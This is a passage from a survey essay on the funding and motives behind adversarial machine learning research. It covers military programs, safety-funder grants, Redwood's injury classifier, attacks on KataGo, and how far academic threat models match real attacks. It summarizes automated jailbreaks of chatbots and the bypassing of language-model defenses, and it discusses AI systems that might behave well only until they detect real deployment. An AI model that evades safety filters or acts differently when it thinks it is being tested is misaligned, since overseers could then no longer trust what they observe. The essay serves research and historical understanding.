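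That was a middling sum for DARPA. In its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), DARPA requested $26.05 million for fiscal 2020 for a program on AI systems that can explain their decisions. It requested $25.55 million for Assured Autonomy, a program to guarantee that vehicles and other machines that use machine learning behave safely in uncertain surroundings. Assured Autonomy paid for formal verification, the field that produced Reluplex, and its description mentions no attacker. DARPA therefore planned to spend more in fiscal 2020 on preventing accidents with learning systems than on protecting them from deception, although only part of the Assured Autonomy money can have gone to work on how neural networks behave on altered inputs.

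Both programs were small compared with overall spending on AI. *The 3 major security threats to AI* (Strout, 2019) reports an estimate by Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, that less than 1 percent of spending on AI development addressed such vulnerabilities. DARPA has spent more than $2 billion on its AI Next campaign since 2018, according to DefenseScoop, and GARD's estimated cost is about 3 or 4 percent of that.

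### Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

GARD's most visible products were free tools for testing defenses. Bruce Draper, who had taken over as program manager, compared this approach to cryptography, where researchers publish their systems and invite others to break them. In a news release about the tools, DARPA (2021) complained that existing evaluation methods were few and lacked rigor, much as Carlini and other security researchers had for years.

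The testbed, called Armory, lets a researcher choose a defense, an attack and a scenario, run the combination, and repeat the same test later or on another computer. Most of its attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of code for attacking and protecting models. IBM released the toolbox in 2018, before GARD began, and DARPA later paid through the program to add data, evaluation methods and complete testing procedures.

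MITRE contributed scenarios and data, including APRICOT, a collection of photographs of adversarial patches. These are printed patterns that cause an object detector to miss objects or detect objects that are not there. Because the patches were photographed in real places, the images include the shadows, odd angles and blur that a purely digital attack avoids. Researchers can use them to test defenses against physical attacks without having to print and photograph patches themselves.

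Google Research supplied GARD with a self-study course of defenses with known flaws. Students break these defenses to learn how to find the same mistakes in their own work. This is very probably the course that later supplied the simplified defenses in *AutoAdvExBench*, a measure of AI ability.

GARD was also meant to serve the Pentagon. Turek said that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and that the office could adapt them to military needs. The Pentagon had set up the office in 2022 to spread the use of AI across the armed forces. Turek's example of the danger was a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus. The Pentagon planned to close GARD in fiscal 2024 and requested no money for it in fiscal 2025. DARPA programs normally end this way, so the closure is not evidence that the agency considered GARD a failure.

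### SABER

DARPA's next program on the subject pays people to attack AI systems. DARPA published the solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, in March 2025. SABER is assembling an AI "red team", a group that attacks a system on behalf of its owner to find the weaknesses before an enemy does. The targets are ground vehicles and drones that use AI to steer or recognize objects.

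DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a program in which several contractors develop ways of attacking AI. These may include printed patches, poisoned training data, hacked sensors and electronic warfare. Another contractor combines the attacks into a single toolkit. A government team then uses the toolkit in field exercises, each lasting at least a week, against vehicles that a separate "blue team" operates. The attackers will know everything about the target in some exercises and almost nothing in others. The program excludes language models and other generative AI.

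SABER reverses almost every rule that connected GARD to the public literature. GARD's teams built defenses and were not allowed to invent attacks. SABER's teams invent attacks, and DARPA states that the program "is not interested in defense". SABER tests almost only military systems, which GARD avoided. Participants in its exercises need at least a SECRET clearance, and anyone who wants to publish must first get DARPA's approval. SABER comes closer than GARD to studying a real threat, but few of its findings are likely to appear on a list like Carlini's.

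DARPA began awarding the contracts in early 2026. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million, according to the contract-tracking site BidPulsar. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems to assess vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. According to HigherGov, another contract tracker, DARPA had received 51 bids, and the BAE contract runs until the end of January 2028. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop attacks that work on physical objects. The three awards total about $12.6 million. All three companies should still be in the first half of their work.

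### Did the military money make the field grow?

GARD cannot have started the field's growth, which was already rapid two years earlier. When DARPA opened the program, it described "a rapidly proliferating field of research" with dozens of proposed attacks and defenses, and its web page still uses the same words. Before GARD existed, security researchers who broke defenses had helped persuade the Pentagon to fund better ones. DARPA wrote in the solicitation that the field was becoming pessimistic because attacks kept defeating defenses, and gave this as a reason for a new program.

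The earlier army and air force grants do pass this test of timing, but they went to security specialists who had other possible funders.

A defender of military funding could reply that most of the literature, including about 12,700 of the papers on Carlini's list, is newer than GARD. A field can start on its own and still need money to continue. DARPA's funding lasted four years, long enough to support a doctoral student through most of a degree.

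The budget limits how much of that growth GARD can have paid for. Even if each paper cost only $50,000, which is low for an American university, and DARPA spent nothing on testbeds, data or companies' overheads, the program could have funded only about 1,300 to 1,700 papers, or 10 to 13 percent of the total. The true share is probably much lower, because much of the money went to software and to contractors who publish little.

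Geography also suggests that GARD was not the main cause of the growth after 2019, since its known teams were American and most of that growth was in other countries. The program may still have had an effect, because American output might have fallen further without DARPA's money.

Shared tools are a better argument for GARD, because they can help researchers whom DARPA never paid. But CleverHans, Foolbox and IBM's toolbox were already free to download, and AutoAttack came from a group in Germany. Without GARD, researchers would have had less data on physical attacks and a less complete version of IBM's library. That would have made little difference to most of them, who wanted to run the standard experiments on photographs.

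GARD ended in fiscal 2024, but Waseda University's monthly count of papers for the year to September 2026 was above the average of the previous six years. If the field had depended on GARD, the number should have started to fall after the program ended. The count uses a different method from Carlini's, and research can take a year or two to appear after funding ends, so these figures could hide a small decline, but not a collapse.

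## Safety-motivated authors and funders

GARD excluded random noise because chance almost never produces the inputs that an attacker can find. Safety researchers conclude from the same fact that random testing will miss those inputs, so someone has to search for them.

### Searching for failures that nobody wants

To be 95 percent sure that its system fails less than once in a billion uses, a team would need to run about three billion random tests without a failure. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. A capable adversary can search for failures much faster, and if the adversary finds none, one is unlikely to occur by chance. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini applies this argument to a model that might happen to discover how to deceive its user, even with no outside attacker.

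A successful attack proves that a system can fail, but not that it will ever fail by accident. If an attack fails, that is reassuring only if the attacker was skilled and searched everything the system might encounter. More than thirty published defenses looked sound until a better attacker tried to break them.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, worry about a harder case, AI systems whose aims conflict with those of their operators. Such a system might behave well until its inputs showed that it was in real use. Or it might misbehave at random, but so rarely that it would probably do so only after release, when it handles many more inputs than in training. A tester who could not imitate real use convincingly would find nothing wrong with the first kind of system. The worst-case argument is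 therefore much weaker for AI that can recognize a test than for an image classifier. Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor, later wrote a post titled "Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence that models aren't scheming", listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Adversarial Training* page.

### How safety researchers came to the subject

Jacob Steinhardt, who later worked on certified defenses, was one of the first to connect adversarial examples and AI safety. As a doctoral student in 2015, Steinhardt wrote the essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* to encourage other AI researchers to explain their own views of the risks. One of its headings, "Long-term Goals, Near-term Research", describes fairly well how safety researchers later used adversarial examples. By August, Steinhardt was also a science advisor to Open Philanthropy, a funder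 that was investigating the risks of advanced AI, according to its *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015).

The essay mentions $10 million that had recently become available for research on making AI safe and beneficial. Elon Musk had given the money to the Future of Life Institute. The institute wanted to involve economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as specialists in computer security and formal methods, and in July 2015 it divided about $7 million among 37 projects. These grants came before the field's rapid growth, so unlike GARD they could have helped to start it. But they covered AI safety as a whole, and only a small part can have paid for work on adversarial examples. The clearest link is the 2018 paper extending the certified defense, in which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang thank the institute.

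In 2016 Steinhardt wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei, Olah and other researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI and Berkeley. It became a standard introduction to AI safety. They wrote that they strongly supported research on security but had chosen a different subject, accidents, meaning harmful behavior that nobody intended. Of their five problems, the closest to adversarial examples is robustness to distributional shift, which means coping with conditions unlike those in training. For instance, a robot that has learned to clean offices might do something dangerous in a factory. The paper mentions adversarial examples only briefly, as a weakness of neural networks that might let an AI system exploit a learned measure of success.

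OpenAI gave adversarial examples a more prominent place the next year. Its post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) calls them "a good aspect of security to work on" because they are "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers can address in the short term. The post's security example is an altered stop sign. It also reports that tiny changes to the screen can make a program playing Pong move its paddle down when it should go up. In both cases, according to the post, an algorithm does something its designers did not intend, which is also the central worry about far more capable AI.

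Goodfellow and Papernot, two of the post's six authors, had already published major papers on adversarial examples. The post therefore shows established researchers giving a safety reason for their existing subject, rather than safety researchers starting a new one. Other safety researchers followed the field from outside it. In *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, a report for the Future of Life Institute's website, Krakovna (2017) described many interesting security papers at the conference and worried that altered images could stop self-driving cars from recognizing pedestrians.

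By 2021 adversarial examples were an established item on lists of safety problems. Hendrycks (2021), in *Unsolved ML safety problems*, summarized a research agenda written with Carlini, Steinhardt and John Schulman of OpenAI. The agenda brought together a security researcher and people motivated by safety. It divides robustness into two problems, adversarial threats and "long tails", meaning rare and extreme events. Hendrycks had previously tested how well image classifiers cope with blur, snow and other damage not caused by an attacker, the kind of robustness that GARD excluded. CSET also covered adversarial examples as a reliability problem in its series of introductions to AI safety.

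### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the main safety funder of this research. It recommends grants, and the foundation Good Ventures pays for most of them. An early one was a $100,000 gift to Stanford for work by Dan Boneh, a professor of computer security, and Florian Tramèr, then his doctoral student. Open Philanthropy called the gift "a small nudge" and made it mainly because it believed that Tramèr was already doing excellent research, that machine learning security would be very important for AI safety, and that more money would move the field in a good direction.

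Most of the larger grants came in 2021 and 2022. Cihang Xie's first grant dates from January 2021 (Good Ventures, *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)*, 2023), Robin Jia's grant from August 2021 (Good Ventures, *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, 2021), and Chaowei Xiao's from August 2022 (Good Ventures, *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*, 2022). The table combines the two grants that Xie and Raghunathan each received.

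| Recipient | University | Amount | Earlier work on adversarial examples | Grant page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | adversarial training with PGD, 2017 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | coauthor of Mądry's 2017 paper | Good Ventures |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | breaks of thirteen defenses, 2020 | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthias Bethge | Tübingen | $575,000 | head of the group that released Foolbox | Open Philanthropy |
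| Aditi Raghunathan | Berkeley, then Carnegie Mellon | $431,064 | certified defenses, 2018 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $379,000 | a defense that resizes images at random, 2018 | Good Ventures |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | coauthor of Mądry's 2017 paper | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | Berkeley | $330,000 | the Carlini–Wagner attack, 2016 | Open Philanthropy |
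| Dawn Song | Berkeley | $330,000 | coauthor of the stop sign attack, 2018 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | certified defenses, 2017 and 2019 | Good Ventures |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | attacks on reading-comprehension models, 2017 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | AutoAttack, 2020 | Open Philanthropy |
| Chaowei Xiao | Arizona State | $200,000 | coauthor of the stop sign attack, 2018 | Good Ventures |
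| Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr | Stanford | $100,000 | a stronger form of one-step adversarial training, 2017 | Open Philanthropy |

These grants add up to about $6.4 million. According to Open Philanthropy, the funder's smallest payment, $2,351, went to Steinhardt and three others for computing costs in a study of attacks that a defense's designers had not foreseen. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* lists another $1.1 million for Steinhardt in December 2019, but that grant also covered subjects such as how AI systems can learn human values. Including it would raise the total to about $7.5 million.

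Either total is about a tenth of GARD's estimated cost. At $50,000 a paper, $6.4 million would pay for fewer than 130 papers, or about 1 percent of those added to Carlini's list between 2019 and 2025, so this money could have mattered only because of who received it.

Every recipient in the table had already worked on adversarial examples. About 70 percent of the money went to people who had helped write at least one of the field's twelve landmark papers. Open Philanthropy was well placed to identify them because Catherine Olsson, who investigated many of the grants, had coauthored a 2018 paper on adversarial examples with Carlini, Goodfellow and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher.

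The best-known recipients also had other funding. Hein's group lists support from the German Research Foundation and the Carl Zeiss Foundation on its University of Tübingen page. AutoAttack appeared in 2020, before most of these grants. The grants probably paid for more students and computing on a subject that Mądry, Wagner, Kolter and Hein would have studied anyway.

The money may have made more difference to younger researchers. Five of the grants, totaling $2.2 million, supported what Open Philanthropy called early-career research by Schmidt, Brendel, Tsipras, Jia and Xie. New professors have few other grants and must decide what their first students will work on. Xie's second grant, of $114,000, paid the salaries and other costs of two graduate students. Raghunathan received $87,829 as a postdoctoral researcher, according to Open Philanthropy, and then $343,235 to lead research on adversarial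 examples as a professor at Carnegie Mellon. That support may have helped keep Raghunathan on the subject, though Raghunathan had already worked on it for at least three years.

The grants also complicate any count of security and safety research, because Wagner, Song and Boneh are security specialists rather than safety researchers, even though Open Philanthropy funded them.

### A story writer that must not hurt anyone

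Redwood's experiment directly tested whether adversarial training could make a system safe enough for situations where one failure would be catastrophic. Christiano had proposed the project, and Redwood funded it. The project's leader, Daniel Ziegler, had come from OpenAI's alignment team, according to AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview.

The researchers' harmless stand-in for a catastrophe was a classifier accepting a story sentence in which someone got hurt. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. The classifier, a second model, estimated whether the new sentence described or implied an injury. The system kept drawing new sentences until the classifier accepted one.

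Unlike most research on images, the project put no limit on how far an adversarial example could differ from an ordinary input. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to find all of the classifier's weaknesses, because a future AI system might deliberately try to get past such a filter. They started with 166,210 passages that people had labeled, then replaced some of them with adversarial examples from three rounds of attack:

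1. Contractors wrote 1,492 passages by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would miss.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce 12,514 more.
3. Contractors rewrote 4,904 passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each lowered the classifier's score.

The tool let people do something like a gradient attack on text, one word at a time, while making sure the passage still described an injury.

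Ziegler and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the average time contractors needed to fool the classifier from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The contractors' examples also seemed less serious after the training. In a sample of ten against the original classifier, the worst revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst after adversarial training only hinted that a character's father was dead.

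Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The original classifier missed 2 of 2,447 harmful passages, and the three adversarially trained versions each missed 2 or 3. The failure rate was this low because the filter used a very strict threshold. It rejected more than half of the sentences the story model proposed, yet readers liked the accepted ones about as much as unfiltered ones. With so few failures, random testing could not show whether one version was safer than another, as the worst-case argument predicts.

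The researchers hoped for a system that never failed, but they fell well short. After they published the paper, one of them spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, which the classifier gave a 0.10 percent chance of describing an injury. The classifier was small, and contractors had mostly supplied borderline cases, so better training might have prevented this failure. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what adversarial training could achieve, but it shows that a team with a clear safety motive ran into the same trouble as the designers of image defenses.

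### Beating a superhuman Go program

Safety researchers had often assumed that more capable systems would also be more robust, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. If so, there would be little safety reason to work on adversarial examples. FAR.AI and its partners tested the assumption on the board game Go, where the best programs are far stronger than any person.

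In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent to steer the game into positions that KataGo misjudged, without altering KataGo's inputs. The opponent could only place stones or pass, like any other player. These positions are adversarial examples in the broad sense.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. The opponent learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, in three steps:

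1. It started with random play against an early, weak version of KataGo.
2. When planning a move, it consulted KataGo's own network to predict the reply, and it learned only from its own moves.
3. Once it was winning often enough, it faced a later version of KataGo, or one that searched further ahead.

The first opponent won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could still change the result, and the opponent lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new opponent, using about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's training. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, already a superhuman level, and 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million. KataGo typically estimated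 its chance of winning at more than 99 percent until shortly before it lost the ring.

The new opponent played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and won more than 90 percent of the time against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded with a mild form of adversarial training, starting a small share of practice games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defense and two others. A new opponent with only 6 percent as much training as KataGo used a different attack to win 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version, which searched a modest 512 positions per move. A May 2024 version searching 65,536 positions per move still lost 56 percent of games to a new form of the ring attack.

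For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker with less than 5 percent as much training won 81 percent of games against it. That figure fell to 4 percent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. The third defense replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. That program lost 78 percent of games even when it searched 65,536 positions.

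These results are strong evidence against the idea that capability alone brings robustness. Go also seems an easier place than most to achieve robustness, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and the game rewards good defense. But it is only one game, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from learning by self-play, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter certain positions.

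The safety motive is easier to identify in research on KataGo than in most image research, because few people need protection from attacks on a Go program. Wang and colleagues write that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars "could have dire consequences". FAR.AI employed three of the five researchers on the later study and paid for their work.

### When alignment became the thing to attack

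Language models gave safety researchers a more immediate reason to care about adversarial examples. A classifier that labels a cat "guacamole" has made a harmless mistake, but developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and they often call this training alignment. Finding a prompt that gets past the refusal is an attack on a deployed product and also shows that the alignment training failed, so the same experiment counts as both security and safety research.

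In July 2023, Andy Zou, Zico Kolter, Nicholas Carlini and three colleagues showed that an automated search could find text that made several chatbots comply with requests they would normally refuse. Text found using models they could inspect also worked on some commercial chatbots whose internals they could not see. Szegedy's team had found similar transfer between image classifiers ten years earlier. The researchers came from Carnegie Mellon, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and the engineering company Bosch. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, provided computing. Grants came from military funders, namely DARPA and the Air Force and Army research offices, and from the National Science Foundation.

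Researchers who knew how to break image defenses were well placed to test defenses for language models, and some took roles at AI companies. Kolter joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in 2024, and Carlini moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested twelve language model defenses and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

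Safety funding also shifted toward language models. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* (2025) describes a $3.39 million gift for a project led by Dawn Song to measure how well language models can carry out cyberattacks. The gift is ten times the size of Song's earlier grant for adversarial robustness and accounts for more than half of the $6.4 million in the table. However, the project does not measure how attackers can fool the models.

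Safety's share of the field almost certainly rose after 2023, but part of the rise comes from how researchers label their work. Researchers who get a chatbot to misbehave can call the same result a jailbreak, a security flaw or an alignment failure.

### Carlini's warning and the replies

In the 2024 talk, Carlini told alignment researchers that they were about to repeat the history of adversarial examples under worse conditions. Image researchers could define their goal exactly, as the correct label on every permitted image, but nobody has a function that equals one whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and zero otherwise. An attacker following gradients also needs a goal that changes smoothly, and words cannot change by tiny amounts. Researchers could work around this by rewarding a model for beginning its reply with an agreeable phrase, but if that attack failed, another way of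 asking might still succeed.

Carlini's advice was to choose a problem that does not include the whole adversarial example problem, "Because if it is, you're going to lose."

Adam Gleave, who helped lead the Go research, submitted a question about whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might, because a prompt offers an attacker far fewer possibilities than a million continuously varying pixel values. Carlini worried more that researchers might solve the problem without being able to tell, because he doubted that anyone knew how to judge a defense for a language model.

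Safety researchers have answered this worry in several ways, some of them before the talk. Redwood's team concluded that it had chosen the wrong kind of failure to study. Its classifier could miss an injury just by misunderstanding a sentence, but the catastrophes the team feared, such as an AI system hacking its own data center, require great skill. A system capable of such an act only has to refrain from it, which may be easier to train than perfect understanding. This is close to Carlini's advice, though it helps only if training removes the inclination to do harm.

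Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of Go training used 18 times as much computing for the attackers as for the defense, so they recommend finding ways to produce varied attacks with less computing. They also suggest defenses that keep learning during an attack, instead of a fixed model that an attacker can study for as long as necessary.

FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that many existing plans for aligning AI will fail if advanced systems remain easy to exploit, so safety researchers cannot simply leave the problem to others.

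Stanislav Fort's reply is nearly the opposite of Carlini's advice. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Fort calls adversarial attacks in computer vision "a baby version of general AI alignment", and takes a similar position in a 2026 paper with Salvatore and Ganguli. On this view, images are still worth studying after ten years of slow progress because researchers can measure success on them.

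## Whether the stated security motive matched real attacks

If worry about attackers shaped the research on defenses, the attackers in its experiments should resemble people who attack real systems. In July 2018 Gilmer and four other machine learning researchers (four of the five were at Google) compared the two and found little resemblance. They concluded that papers on defenses had mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem.

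### The rules of the game

Well over fifty of the papers Gilmer and colleagues reviewed used the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly drawn input, such as a photograph from a test set, may change it by at most epsilon, and wins if the model then gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues asked when a real attacker would have to start from an assigned input and stay within epsilon of it. They divided attackers into five groups by what an attacker can submit to the model, and looked for realistic cases of each.

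| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input, with changes that nobody could detect | none found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | a pirated broadcast |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that would seem real to a person | a disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition while guards watch |
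| Content-constrained input | anything that carries a required message or function | spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | anything at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) found no convincing example of a product or service that an attacker could beat only with undetectable changes. Subtle changes often help an attacker, who may be able to use the same trick for longer. But if a subtle change fails, the attacker can try an obvious one or start from a different input.

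In their pay-per-view case, a pirate streams a boxing match to people who have not paid for it. The website's software compares each stream with the official broadcast and shuts down any that match. The picture has to remain watchable, but it does not have to look like the original, because the viewers want the pirate to succeed. The pirate can crop the picture, put a wide border around it or film a television screen, and real pirates do such things. Any of these changes many pixels by far more than the 8 units out of 255 that image defenses usually allow. A network that was perfectly robust to changes within that limit could therefore still miss the stream, even if the pirate knew nothing about gradients.

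Gilmer and colleagues also examined the dangers that papers on defenses mention. Altered stop signs were a common example after the sticker demonstrations, but someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. That takes no expertise and works against every model. Papernot and colleagues' altered check might work less well than traditional forgery, because a teller who looked at its image would see that the software had read the wrong amount.

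The researchers then tried a content-preserving attack on Mądry and colleagues' digit network, which was the best defense for handwritten digits under the usual rules. They changed the background as much as they liked but left the pen strokes alone, and the network's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, drawing a line across the digit at a random angle, took a median of six attempts to cause a mistake.

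An attacker can also submit ordinary inputs, unaltered, until the model gets one wrong. Many defenses make this easier because they reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a defense loses a points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains b points on attacked ones. It reduces the total number of mistakes only if the share of inputs that come from attackers is greater than

a / (a + b).

An ordinary network classifies about 95 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but almost none under attack. Mądry and colleagues' network classifies 87.1 percent correctly without an attack and 44.0 percent under attack. It loses 7.9 points on ordinary photographs and gains about 44 on attacked ones, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers supply more than about 15 percent of the photographs. For another defense, Gilmer and colleagues give a threshold of 7.1 percent. These calculations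 count all mistakes equally, but a bank might accept many small errors to prevent one large theft.

Gilmer and colleagues exempt earlier research on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism, but note that the newer literature on defenses had mostly developed without close connections to that research. Evans, a security researcher, argued in the abstract of a May 2018 keynote that the prevailing definitions of adversarial examples were probably not the right ones and asked whether they were leading the field astray. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still described it as unclear how the usual threat model applied to vision systems in real use.

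### "Real attackers guess"

At a July 2022 seminar on machine learning security, people from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), from universities and companies, tried to check this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

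A security company then gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognize fake websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector's output was uncertain for some 9,000 samples. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the others, they found tricks that security specialists have known for decades.

This sample could not reveal every kind of attack. The gradient attack that Biggio and colleagues designed in 2013 makes a detector as confident as possible in the wrong answer, so a page altered that way would not have been among the uncertain ones. Apruzzese and colleagues consider whether real attackers compute gradients and conclude, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

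A deployed system can differ greatly from a model in an experiment. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, which mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Because the verdict draws on several layers and arrives after a delay, spammers can't easily tell which change helped. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, contestants could query the detector directly, but the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the subject, and needed 320 and 608 queries.

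Surveys of people who build AI systems had similar results. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether they had seen anyone circumvent an AI system at work, and 17.3 percent had. Only five of them described an attack on machine learning itself, and three of those attacks were evasion. In one, job applicants spammed a recruiting system. The other two were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Another practitioner, asked about a different threat, had watched users carry out a black-box attack by guesswork, posting comments to find out what set off the spam and abuse filters and then sharing what they learned.

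*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed a larger group, 271 practitioners, about what outsiders could see and do. In 4.1 percent of cases, outsiders had the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, and in 34.6 percent they had the access needed for a black-box attack. Eight of eleven papers on black-box attacks used methods that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 percent of the practitioners reported a limit in that range. About 16 percent allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about as many set no limit. These results count against the more sweeping forms of the criticism, because about a third of the systems were open to some version of the attack, even though few would face the all-knowing attacker assumed in most defense papers.

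Industry was slow to act on the research. Anderson (2021) reported in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* that researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on attacks against machine learning in six years, yet almost 90 percent of organizations in a then-recent survey said they were not equipped to protect their models. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that professionals with a background in cybersecurity worried more about such attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. Their survey of only 12 people is weak evidence that the concern came more from security specialists than from those who ran the models.

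### Newer records of attacks

It is hard to compare the stated security motive with real attacks, partly because few organizations report attacks in a usable form. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) write in *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* that attackers exploit AI systems in a growing number of ways, but that organizations lack guidance on how to describe what happened. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with new ones for *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, but had only 32 incidents, many of which resulted from neglect of ordinary security practices.

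*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) uses a much larger collection from August 2026, with 7,714 incidents, but it does not settle whether the security motive matched real attacks. About 95 percent of the incidents with a usable label come from public databases of software vulnerabilities. These databases record flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, and the entries used here mostly concern conventional exploits and data leaks. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells AI security, complains in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* that researchers still work mainly in laboratories and know little about how attackers target AI.

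The 2023 conclusion still holds for some applications. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of systems that detect network intruders, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. A real intruder has no access to the model, cannot easily query it, and can get further by making simple changes without knowledge of the model.

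### Where attackers do adapt

Phishers, spammers and malware authors constantly change what they send so that it gets past filters. For *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (2025), Boulila, Dacier and colleagues collected phishing messages that employees of five companies had reported over ten months. Every message had passed all of the company's automatic protections, and only the recipient had noticed it. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues note that both real phishing pages and academic attacks get past machine-learning detectors. Malware authors encrypt their programs and vary the code that decrypts them, so each copy looks different.

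All of these are adversarial examples in the broad sense. Real attacks are therefore common, but they rarely look like the ones in most of the literature. The attacker can change almost anything, as long as a malicious program still works or a phishing message still persuades its reader.

Some academic research follows these rules. In the 2025 talk, Biggio describes an automated attack that copies sections of harmless programs into a malicious one, tests many variations and keeps the best. It needs no gradients, leaves the malicious program working, and got past some commercial antivirus products. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the objection that real attackers do not compute gradients. It considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps those that help. Attackers use the gradient mostly to find where in the file to look, so an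 attacker without it can follow the same strategy with less guidance.

### The case for toy games

Goodfellow coauthored the 2018 critique and agreed that small perturbations were "not a current, applied security problem". But in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), he called the standard game "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. Scoring an attack requires the correct label for the altered image. If the change is small enough, the original label still applies, so a computer can score any number of attacks without asking a person.

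Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended defending against small changes to an input as a toy problem in 2014, and hoped that solving it would help with other problems. By 2018 that hope looked doubtful, because adversarial training did not seem to protect against other kinds of change.

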